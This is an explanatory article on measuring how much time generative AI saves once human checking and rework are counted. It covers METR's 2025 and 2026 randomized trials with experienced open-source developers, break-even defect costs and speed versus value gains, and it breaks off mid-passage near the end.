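# Measuring AI productivity net of the human time spent verifying its output

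## What has to be counted when AI saves time

Generative AI drafts text, computer code and analysis in seconds or minutes, but a person usually has to read, test and correct a draft before anyone relies on it. Research on AI productivity net of verification measures how much working time AI still saves once that labour is counted. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares a trial in which programmers needed 56% less time with AI to another in which experienced developers needed 19% more. Published results vary this widely partly because the tasks and people differ, and partly because studies differ in what they count as time.

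Lijo, an independent researcher, illustrates the counting problem with an invented case. Two analysts have to write the same one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. The job takes 90 minutes by hand. Both ask the same AI model for a draft. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and hands over the brief after 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and hands it over after 6 minutes.

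Compared with the 90 minutes the brief takes without AI, the analyst who checked the output spent 62% less time and the analyst who did not spent 93% less. But the brief that took 6 minutes still contains two wrong figures. If a colleague or client later spends more than 28 minutes finding and undoing them, skipping the check will have used more time than it saved, and the person who loses that time is probably not the analyst. Lijo therefore argues for comparing two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until somebody uses the result.

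### The parts of an assisted task

A worker who uses AI spends time instructing it and waiting for the draft. Then comes checking time, the human time that goes into reading, testing or verifying what the AI produced. If the check turns up a fault, there is rework: the human time that goes into correcting or redoing the faulty output. An error still in the work at handover is an escaped defect, and its cost arrives later. In Lijo's model the parts fit together like this:

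time with AI = instructing + waiting + checking + (chance that the draft is faulty × chance that checking finds the fault × time to repair it)

escaped defects per task = chance that the draft is faulty × chance that checking misses the fault

The model assumes that a draft has at most one fault that matters and that a repair always works. Even with these simplifications, it explains why careless checking looks better when only time is measured. A worker who checks less spends fewer minutes reading and also finds fewer faults to repair, and both reduce the time recorded with AI. The loss appears only under escaped defects, which a study that records only time leaves out.

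Manufacturers have long kept similar accounts. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a glossary page from the American Society for Quality, distinguishes appraisal costs (inspecting and verifying), internal failure costs (scrap and rework before delivery) and external failure costs (returns, complaints and warranty claims after delivery). The equivalents for office work and code are checking time, rework and defects found after delivery.

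How people divide their time when working with AI varies a good deal from task to task. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers at one large company to solve a short problem with GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, and then to label a recording of their own session. Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity; writing new code took 14% and waiting 4.2%. Programmers could also accept a suggestion and put off checking it, but when they did, their next activity was verification with a probability of 0.54. Everyone in the study used Copilot, so these figures describe how the programmers spent their time but don't measure whether Copilot saved any.

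On very small tasks, people spend more time instructing the AI than waiting for its answer and reading it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, timed people on tasks that take under five minutes unaided, such as simple arithmetic or naming an Olympic medallist. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, while waiting and reading took 37.6. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 without it, or 17% longer with AI.

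The length of a draft is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper about AI in scientific research, points out that a researcher may have to return to the original sources or run a new experiment to check a result that appeared within moments, and that this takes time even when the result proves sound. The time needed depends on the novelty of the claim, the available evidence, the researcher's expertise and the consequences of relying on the claim. In software, developers also spend time fitting new code into an existing system, which Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, includes in what he calls the oversight burden. His column offers no measurements and draws on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, so it is useful for defining the burden but not for estimating its size.

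### Net time saved, and the price of an error

Net time saved is the share of unaided working time that remains saved after instructing, waiting, checking and rework:

net time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

Both averages cover the time from when the worker receives the task to when they hand over the work. A net time saved of 30% is the same as a −30% change in time.

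The measured time saving can depend on whether a study compares medians or means. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators each extracted data from two trial protocols, once using an empty spreadsheet and once by reviewing and correcting a spreadsheet that AI had filled in. The median time fell by 60 minutes, or 40%, while the mean fell by 47 minutes, or 28%, to about 121 minutes. Lijo recommends comparing means because an employer wants to know how many hours the tool saves in total. He constructs a case in which the typical task takes 10.5% longer with AI while total hours fall by 10.4%. This can happen when a tool adds a little time to many short tasks and saves a lot on a few long ones.

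Lijo measures errors as well as time, taking the share of finished pieces that contain a defect when people work with AI and subtracting the share when they work without it. A defect is anything the owner of the task would send back, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation. To count defects fairly, an independent auditor inspects the finished work from both groups without knowing which pieces involved AI. The difference can be negative, because a tool may catch mistakes the worker would have made alone.

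Many results will then show a tool that saves time and lets more errors through, and whether that is a good bargain depends on what an error costs. Lijo declines to pick a price, on the ground that a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide have no common one. He reports the price at which the decision flips, the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

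In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes on the average task but adds three defective pieces to every hundred finished. It breaks even if each extra defect takes 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) to fix. Over a hundred tasks, the tool saves 1,800 minutes. If each extra defect takes an hour to fix, repairs take 180 minutes and the tool is well worth using. If each takes twenty hours, repairs take 3,600 minutes, twice what the tool saves. A tool that makes people slower but reduces defects is worthwhile only if each defect it prevents would have taken longer than the break-even time to fix. If a tool improves both speed and quality, or worsens both, its net effect is clear without estimating repair time.

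The idea comes from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. Its weak point here is the audit, because auditors miss defects too. If they miss the same share in both groups, the difference between the groups shrinks. If the auditor in the example found only half the defects, the study would report 1.5 extra defects per hundred tasks and a break-even point of 1,200 minutes lost per defect, double the true figure. A firm that loses 900 minutes to each defect would then buy a tool that loses it time overall.

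### The ceiling on speedup

Better models produce fewer faulty drafts, so rework can shrink towards nothing. The other parts stay for as long as somebody writes the instructions and checks the result, and the time with AI can never be less than their sum. Hence a ceiling, which Lijo derives in one line:

speedup ≤ time without AI ÷ (instructing + waiting + checking)

Suppose that with AI, the 90-minute brief takes 3 minutes of instructing, 2 of waiting and 25 of checking. A model that never made a mistake would make the analyst at most three times as fast (67% less time) if the analyst kept checking in the same way. Instant answers would raise that limit only to 3.2 times, while halving the checking time would raise it to 5.1. Most AI benchmarks report accuracy scores, which don't measure the time spent instructing, waiting or checking.

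Lijo presents the ceiling as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design that any part of a job which cannot go faster limits the speedup of the whole. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same thinking to jobs that software can check, such as writing a program that has automatic tests. Human effort hardly grows with the size of the job when such work is routine, but it still grows when the work is novel, because a person has to specify what the result should be and the tests do not supply that specification. On Liang's account, automatic checking reduces the human effort in novel work but does not remove it.

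The ceiling holds for a given amount of checking, but the amount worth doing depends on the model's error rate and the stakes.

### A measured case: damage reports on medical devices

Few studies time the parts of a job separately. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, did so for a German engineer who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. They built a system that drafts his reports with a small language model on a local computer, retrieves older reports and compares the new text with the case file. With the system, he spent 50% less time on writing and 33% less on document research, but twice as long on final review. His total time fell by 30%.

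Those percentages also limit how much of the original time review could have taken. If all the other work had been writing, review must have taken about 13% of the original time for the total to fall by 30%. The more of the other work was research, the smaller that share. Review could therefore have grown from about 13% of the original time to more than a third of the new total. Timing only writing and research would have shown a reduction of between 33% and 50%.

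The longer review was needed to catch errors that the system's own checks missed. In separate tests, those checks caught 83% of false identifiers, dates and numbers and 72% of invented statements. Sigloch and Benzmüller do not say how many errors the finished reports contained, and they did not assess whether the engineer came to rely on the drafts too readily, so their study gives a time saving but no break-even defect cost to compare it with.

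The evidence is also very thin, since it comes from three reports written with the system and three without, all by one expert who had helped to develop it. The timing left out site inspections and telephone calls, which the system does not affect, so the saving on the whole job is smaller than 30%. Even so, the case shows how part of the time saved in writing can be spent on review.

### Trials and intervals

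With three reports on each side, a single awkward case could change the result a lot, and even careful matching may leave one set of cases easier than the other. A randomized trial addresses the matching problem by using chance to decide which tasks or people get AI, so that the two groups resemble each other in everything else, including features nobody recorded. *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, a survey of medical practice in the United Kingdom, adds that the groups may still differ, but by accident rather than through systematic bias.

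Without random assignment, people tend to use AI on tasks where they expect it to help. Comparing those tasks with their other tasks then mixes the effect of the tool with the differences between the tasks, which is called a selection effect. Random assignment avoids this problem, but in most trials a worker does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the trial can estimate the average effect but not how much time AI saved on any particular task.

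Researchers express the remaining uncertainty from chance as a confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If a trial finds a 20% reduction in task time, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to a 10% increase, the best single estimate is a saving, but the data are also compatible with a large saving or a modest slowdown. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true effect if researchers computed them repeatedly from valid studies, not the probability that this one does. The interval also covers only chance variation, so even a narrow one leaves out checking time if the trial stopped the clock before anyone checked the work.

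### How checking drops out of a result

Measuring time only until the draft appears leaves out the time spent checking it. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, in 2025, it described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than human experts. As Lijo notes, that figure reflects only the model's time. The clinical coordinators' measured time included reviewing and correcting the AI's entries, and their saving was correspondingly modest.

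Checking is also easy to overlook when somebody else does it. Software is a clear example because checking is a formal step in the work. A programmer who wants to change a shared project opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes into the project. Other people read the change line by line and comment on it (code review), automatic tests run, and the programmer revises. A maintainer, who is responsible for deciding which changes enter the project, then merges or rejects the pull request. In open-source projects, whose code is public, almost anyone may propose a change, but a small core of experienced people does most of the reviewing.

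Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after Copilot's preview release in 2021. The preview supported only some programming languages, so they compared how activity changed in projects using supported and unsupported languages. Occasional contributors became more productive, especially the least active, who submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own code output fell by 19%. Measuring only the occasional contributors would have shown a clear gain.

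Access to Copilot was not randomly assigned across projects, and Xu and colleagues counted reviews, not the hours they took. The 6.5% rise in reviewing also looks small beside the 19% fall in output, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Still, both changes are in the direction one would expect if faster coding by peripheral contributors creates work for core developers.

Many surveys ask workers how much time AI saves them instead of measuring it, but people are poor judges of this, at least on small tasks. Yu and colleagues had one group predict how long short tasks would take with and without AI, and had another group do them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds per task, while the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the error came from underestimating the time with AI, which people predicted would be 43 seconds but was actually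 86. Their predictions for unaided work were about right, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. Large tasks may be different, since typing a prompt is a trivial part of a day's work. Practice did not correct the error. In a further experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more likely than others to believe it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone.

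## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI

People overestimate how much time AI saves them on tasks of a few minutes, but they might judge better on longer work from their own jobs. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 that allows a comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

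### How the trial worked

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and their maintainers set high standards for proposed changes.

Each developer listed real work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke larger jobs into pieces of roughly two hours or less. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. Because the tasks were defined before the toss, developers could not choose different work for the AI group. AI also could not improve the result simply by producing longer code or splitting one change into several pull requests, as it can in studies that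 count lines or pull requests. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that can complete code, answer questions and act as an agent that searches the project, edits files and runs commands. It mainly ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. But developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, so the result applies to tools that are now nearly two years old.

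Developers reported the active time they spent on each task until the project could merge it. That included understanding the problem, writing and testing code, preparing the pull request and making any changes a reviewer asked for. The reported time therefore includes all of the developer's own checking and rework, but not the time reviewers spent reading the pull requests. If AI made the code slower to review, the trial would not have measured the reviewers' extra time.

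Self-reported times can be wrong, so Becker and colleagues compared them with the length of the developers' screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' reports. Another 27 tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in the average time developers spent on changes after review. Replacing that average with extreme values that favoured one group or the other gave slowdowns of 14% to 23%.

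### What people expected and what happened

Before the result was known, METR also asked outside experts to predict it and paid them according to their accuracy. The experts knew the trial's design and how much experience the developers had with AI tools.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
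| Developers, estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Almost all of the developers' forecasting error was about the time tasks would take with AI. The published totals imply that tasks took about 100 minutes on average without AI and about 135 with it. Developers had forecast an average of 106 minutes for the tasks they went on to do without AI and 87 for those they went on to do with it. The gap between 100 and 135 minutes is wider than the main estimate of 19% partly because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks, which that estimate adjusts for. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern of forecasting errors on short tasks.

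Developers greatly overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they were better at telling which tasks suited it. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings (33% or more), and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. Doing the work did little to correct the overestimate, perhaps because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken with the other method.

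### How much of the delay was checking

To see where the time went, METR paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. METR then removed faulty recordings, tasks on which developers broke the rules, and cases where the reported time did not match the video. This left 74 recordings averaging about 68 minutes each, 44 of them from tasks where AI was allowed.

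With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output (about six minutes in a recording of average length) and 4% waiting for the AI (nearly three minutes).

These shares roughly indicate how much checking contributed to the slowdown. A task that takes 100 minutes unaided takes 119 with AI. If the shares from the recordings hold across the trial, reviewing and cleaning up account for about 11 of the 119 minutes and waiting for about 5. Without any reviewing or cleaning up, the task would still take 108 minutes, 8% longer than without AI, so the labelled checking explains a little over half of the slowdown. Without the waiting too, the task would take between 3% and 4% longer than without AI.

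The rest came from writing prompts and from time when nothing happened on the screen. Newman (2025) notes in *Not So Fast*, which draws on correspondence with the researchers, that developers saved a moderate amount of time on research and writing code but lost more to prompting, waiting and reviewing. They were also idle for considerably longer, which he suggests may be because waiting breaks their concentration.

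The 9% probably understates the time lost to unreliable output. Testing and debugging had a separate label, so time spent running AI-written code to see whether it worked could fall outside the 9%. Time spent writing a new prompt after a bad draft could also be left out. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and each rejected suggestion had already taken time to request, wait for and read. One developer said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

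Three quarters of developers said they read every line of the AI-generated code they accepted, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes.

The breakdown also omits many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, the researchers told Newman. METR began labelling the recordings early and started with the shorter videos. Checking may have taken a larger or smaller share of the time on the missing tasks, so the estimate of "a little over half" is best read as a rough guide to an ordinary task in the trial.

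Fixing faults that the developer missed but a reviewer caught added little time. Lijo, who re-analysed METR's public data, calculates that developers spent 14.9 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9.7 when it was not. The difference is about 5 minutes, or roughly 4% of an average task, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more. The researchers judged the pull requests from the two groups to be of similar quality. But nobody checked the merged code for remaining defects while blinded to which changes involved AI, so it is unclear from the trial whether the extra time led to fewer errors.

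### Why the AI helped so little

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warn that the trial was too small to test each cause reliably, since most tests compare subsets of the 246 tasks or rely on what developers remembered.

The developers' familiarity with their projects is one of the five factors. Before each task in the second half of the trial, developers rated how much experience they had with that kind of work and how much documentation they would need. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. A maintainer who already knows which line to change has little to gain from an AI draft, and describing the change to an AI can take as long as making it. One developer said of the specialized code he maintains, "there is no way agent mode can do better than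 me". Developers reported more benefit from AI on unfamiliar work. One who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) for the first time thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

Three other causes made the AI's drafts worse or harder to use. The projects were large and complex, and developers said the AI handled big files badly and sometimes changed unrelated code, which they then had to find and restore. The AI also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, and that such things are very hard to convey in a prompt. Finally, the output was often unreliable, as the low acceptance rate suggests. All three causes add checking time and rework, some of which the labellers would have recorded under other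 headings.

METR's early tests of coding agents working alone on some of the same projects help explain why a draft that looked nearly finished could still need a lot of attention. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote the core of a change correctly, but they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Maintainers would not merge the change until somebody fixed these problems.

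The fifth cause is over-optimism, which explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. They didn't have to use AI, but they believed it was saving them about a fifth of their time, so they saw no reason to stop.

Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, describes how this can happen in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. He says it is hard to stop asking an AI to retry a difficult problem, even when it has little chance of success, because retrying is more enjoyable than debugging by hand, so he sets himself a time limit. He also thinks people can spend half an hour on social media while "waiting" for an answer that takes thirty seconds, which fits the extra idle time in the recordings. Anthony was one of four developers who were faster with AI. His tasks took 38% less time, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower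 even if they feel faster* (2025), and he says he uses AI only for work he knows it can do reliably.

### Rival explanations

Taking part in a trial of AI tools may have encouraged developers to use them more than they normally would, and several said that it did. Newman counts 70 tasks by developers who said they used AI as normal, 119 by those who said they were experimenting and 57 by those who said they used it as much as possible. Developers who used AI as normal were slowed down less, so overuse may account for part of the slowdown, but even they were not faster than without AI.

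Lack of practice is a more popular explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Simon Willison, a software engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, thinks the trial mainly captured people at the bottom of a steep learning curve. There is little support for this in the data, at least for the first 50 hours of use. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as those who did not, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Developers who used similar editors for tasks with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was not the reason either.

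The trial provides too little evidence to tell whether AI saves time for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. The paper originally showed a saving for the only developer in this group. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He was slower with AI, and including his tasks reduced the group's estimated saving to roughly zero. Even a clear saving among heavy users would be hard to interpret, because people who always work with AI may become slower without it.

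Developers with AI might also have taken longer because they did more. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, though the number of lines varied so much between tasks that this could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Some said AI had led them to make improvements they would otherwise have skipped. But the slowdown was smaller among developers who reported such additions, the opposite of what we would expect if the additions caused it. According to Newman, the researchers read the code and saw at most a slight tendency towards more tests and comments with AI.

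Developers may also have given up some speed for easier work. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A tool that makes the day less tiring may be worth having even if it saves no time. But ease does not explain why developers thought they were faster, unless they mistook ease for speed.

Some features of the trial could have biased the comparison. METR paid developers $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry, but the rate was the same with and without AI. Developers knew which tasks allowed AI and might have worked unusually hard on the others to outperform it. Newman argues that this extra effort would have faded as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown persisted. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after the tasks were randomly assigned, so they could have done the ones without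 AI when they were freshest, though none reported doing so. They rarely broke the rules, using AI in 3 of 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden. They did not use it in about 16% of the labelled recordings where it was allowed. Both behaviours would make the two groups of tasks more alike, which could hide an effect of AI but not create one.

The objection about recruitment is harder to dismiss. People who depend on AI may have chosen not to join because they would have to work without it on half their tasks, and one participant later said this made him unlikely to take part again. METR (2026) reports that a related problem affected the late-2025 repeat of the trial, where some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI.

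### How firm the 19% is

The main estimate comes from a regression that compares tasks which developers expected to be about equally long:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the change in time is e^b − 1. The equation includes the forecast because the coin tosses did not produce perfectly matched groups. Developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI averaged 116 minutes for the AI-allowed tasks and 106 for the others.

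Using logarithms makes the result an average of proportional changes, so a ten-minute task that doubles in length counts as much as a two-hour task that doubles. Lijo prefers to measure the change in total hours, where the two-hour task counts twelve times as much. He calculated both measures from the same 246 tasks. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Adjusted for forecast length | Not adjusted |
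|---|---|---|
| Average proportional change | +19% (−0.2% to +42%) | +23% (+1% to +50%) |
| Change in total hours | +24% (+0.4% to +53%) | +34% (+9% to +64%) |

The change in total hours is larger mainly because times with AI were more spread out, and a few very slow tasks add a lot to the total but have less influence on an average of logarithms. Lijo found little evidence that AI was worse on longer tasks. The 34% is the difference between the raw averages. Part of it reflects the harder tasks in the AI group, so 24% is the better figure for total hours.

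Lijo's interval around the 19% just includes zero, while the one METR published, from 2% to 39%, does not. The two calculations differ in how they account for the small number of developers. Tasks by the same person tend to be similar, so 246 tasks from 16 people provide less information than the same number from 246 people. Lijo recalculated the result 16 times, leaving out a different developer each time, and used the variation between the results to set the width of the interval. In his simulations with 16 workers, intervals of this kind contained the true change in total hours the intended 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a common alternative.

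The interval's distance from the forecasts matters more than whether it ends just above or just below zero. The data are compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from almost nothing to 40%, but not with the time savings of 24% forecast by the developers or nearly 40% forecast by the experts. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI did not save these developers much time on average than that it slowed them by any particular amount. Lijo estimates that a trial with this much variation would need about 1,350 tasks, and proportionally more developers, to detect a 10% change reliably.

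An average also can't show how often AI helped. Suppose three tasks took 60, 90 and 120 minutes without AI, and three comparable tasks took 70, 100 and 130 with it. AI may have added ten minutes to every task. Or perhaps the task that took 70 minutes with AI would have taken 90 without it, the one that took 100 would have taken 120, and the one that took 130 would have taken 60. AI would then have helped on two of the three tasks. The recorded times and their averages are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which happened. Lijo applies this reasoning to METR's data and finds that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

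### Why earlier trials found large savings

Earlier randomized trials had given programmers the same set task, with or without AI. In the best known, Sida Peng and colleagues, including researchers from GitHub, asked 95 developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 56% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, though it comes from a single short exercise. At Google, Elise Paradis and colleagues found that AI cut the time spent on another set task by about 21%.

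At least in the Copilot trial, better AI cannot explain the larger savings, because the participants used a weaker model than METR's developers had. The work was very different. Peng's participants started from nothing, so they did not have to fit their code into a million existing lines or follow unwritten rules. Simple web servers are also common in the public code that models learn from. Most importantly, checking took little effort, because the developers could see the automatic tests their program had to pass, and the program was finished once it passed them.

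The developers in METR's trial had to write code that would pass review as well as tests, and they would have to keep working with it afterwards. They were also much faster without AI than a newcomer would have been, which left less time to save. Becker and colleagues therefore say that their result is compatible with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

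## The repeat of the trial with coding agents, and why its result is unclear

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to see how the effect of AI was changing. By then, many programmers had started using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through many steps with little human input. The new estimates lean towards AI saving time, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps.

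The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a more varied set of projects, some smaller, newer and less mature. As before, METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI for each task they submitted.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
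|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that online posts reported the −18% as an "18% productivity boost", which METR did not claim. Both new intervals include zero.

The shift from +19% to −18% still looks large. If the two estimates are independent, their intervals suggest it is somewhat bigger than chance alone would usually produce. But the +19% covers all 16 original developers, and only ten of them came back, so part of the shift may reflect the change in who took part.

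Trials also differ in ways that a confidence interval leaves out, such as how people record their time. A reanalysis of the first trial, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, uses the typical variation between trials in medicine and economics to estimate the effect of such differences. With that much variation, a repeat could give anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase, even if AI had not improved. The range depends on figures from other fields because a single trial contains no information about how much trials vary. It is probably too wide for the ten developers who took part in both trials.

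### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's main difficulty was that developers were less willing to work without AI. More of them than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it, even when paid. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The share of tasks withheld is unknown. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the distortion.

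Both selection effects make AI look less helpful than it is if the missing people and tasks are those that would gain the most from it. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the bias by giving developers less reason to accept work they disliked, but METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the time saved.

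People may also refuse to work without AI because it is tiring, even when it is no slower. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber, and most developers in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down. So a refusal is weak evidence about speed. The tasks developers withheld are better evidence, because developers in the first trial could tell fairly well which tasks suited AI.

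*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the new data, found a similar pattern. It estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. TFD then supposed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as the most favourable cases in the data. Under those assumptions, the estimated reduction was roughly 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large saving, gives no confidence intervals and warns that no such method can truly correct for missing data.

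AI may also save far more time on the withheld tasks than on any task in the data. If a task takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, AI cuts the time by 90%. Suppose AI cuts time by 6% on the submitted tasks, and the withheld ones would have taken up a fifth of all unaided working hours. The overall change is −11% if AI cuts the time on the withheld tasks by 30%, and −23% if it cuts it by 90%, but the trial provides no way to distinguish between these cases.

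### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR does not say which way this biases the estimate. If developers gave up on tasks that were taking unexpectedly long, the remaining data would understate how long tasks take without AI, and AI would again look less helpful than it is. Adjusting for the forecast length would not fix this, since nobody had forecast the overrun. If developers dropped tasks for reasons unrelated to length, the estimate would barely change.

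Agents also make working time harder to record, because a developer can do something else while they run. For example, a task might take an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer might spend 10 minutes giving instructions, 40 minutes on unrelated work and 20 minutes checking the result. AI would appear to add 17% to the time if the developer recorded all 70 minutes, but to halve it if they recorded only the 30 minutes of attention. The 30-minute record is closer to the human time spent, but it may leave out time lost in switching between tasks. The error can go in either direction, depending on what each developer recorded.

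Measuring a person's whole day avoids having to divide it between tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. It measured each person's time by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, with each window counted once however many agents were running. An AI model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work by hand. By this measure, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person, so AI changed the time needed by −33% to −92%. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR concludes that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate how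 much time agents can save.

But this method can miss checking time. Someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing anything adds little or nothing to the recorded total. The AI model's estimates of how long the work would take without AI were also usually longer than the staff's own estimates. METR treats the results as a soft upper bound.

Some developers in the second trial also said their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in the amount of documentation or the number of tests. The change in time understates the benefit of AI if their work was better with it, and overstates the benefit if their work was worse. METR published no count of escaped defects, so nobody can calculate a break-even defect cost from this trial.

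### Speed gain and value gain

Some developers told METR that they now chose different tasks, ones that suited agents. Saving a lot of time on such tasks may not mean that developers get much more useful work done. Researchers also use the word *productivity* loosely. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that studies applied it to completion times, developers' perceptions, and counts of commits or lines of code.

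METR distinguishes old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, from new tasks, which the same person chooses once AI is available.

speed gain on old tasks = (time for old tasks without AI ÷ time for old tasks with AI) − 1

speed gain on new tasks = (time for new tasks without AI ÷ time for new tasks with AI) − 1

value gain = (value produced in a day with AI ÷ value produced in a day without AI) − 1

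These gains are on a different scale from changes in time. Doing eight hours' work in six hours is a speed gain of 33% and a change in time of −25%.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't change the time needed for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, so they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day.

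With AI, the old tasks would take 6 hours instead of 8 (4 for the documents and 2 for the pull requests), a speed gain of 33%. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours (4 for the documents and 8 for the pull requests). With AI they take 8, a speed gain of 50%.

The value gain lies between the two. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix of work and produce a third more of everything in the same eight hours. If the engineer prefers a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so the value gain is at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two thirds of the new mix in eight hours but preferred the old one. The new mix is worth at most one and a half times the old, so the value gain is at most 50%. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result for a person who chooses tasks to get the most value and for whom doubling every kind of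 output doubles the value.

To get a single figure, METR assumes that value equals the square root of documents times pull requests. The gap between the measures widens as AI speeds up one activity more than the other. In the second column below, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

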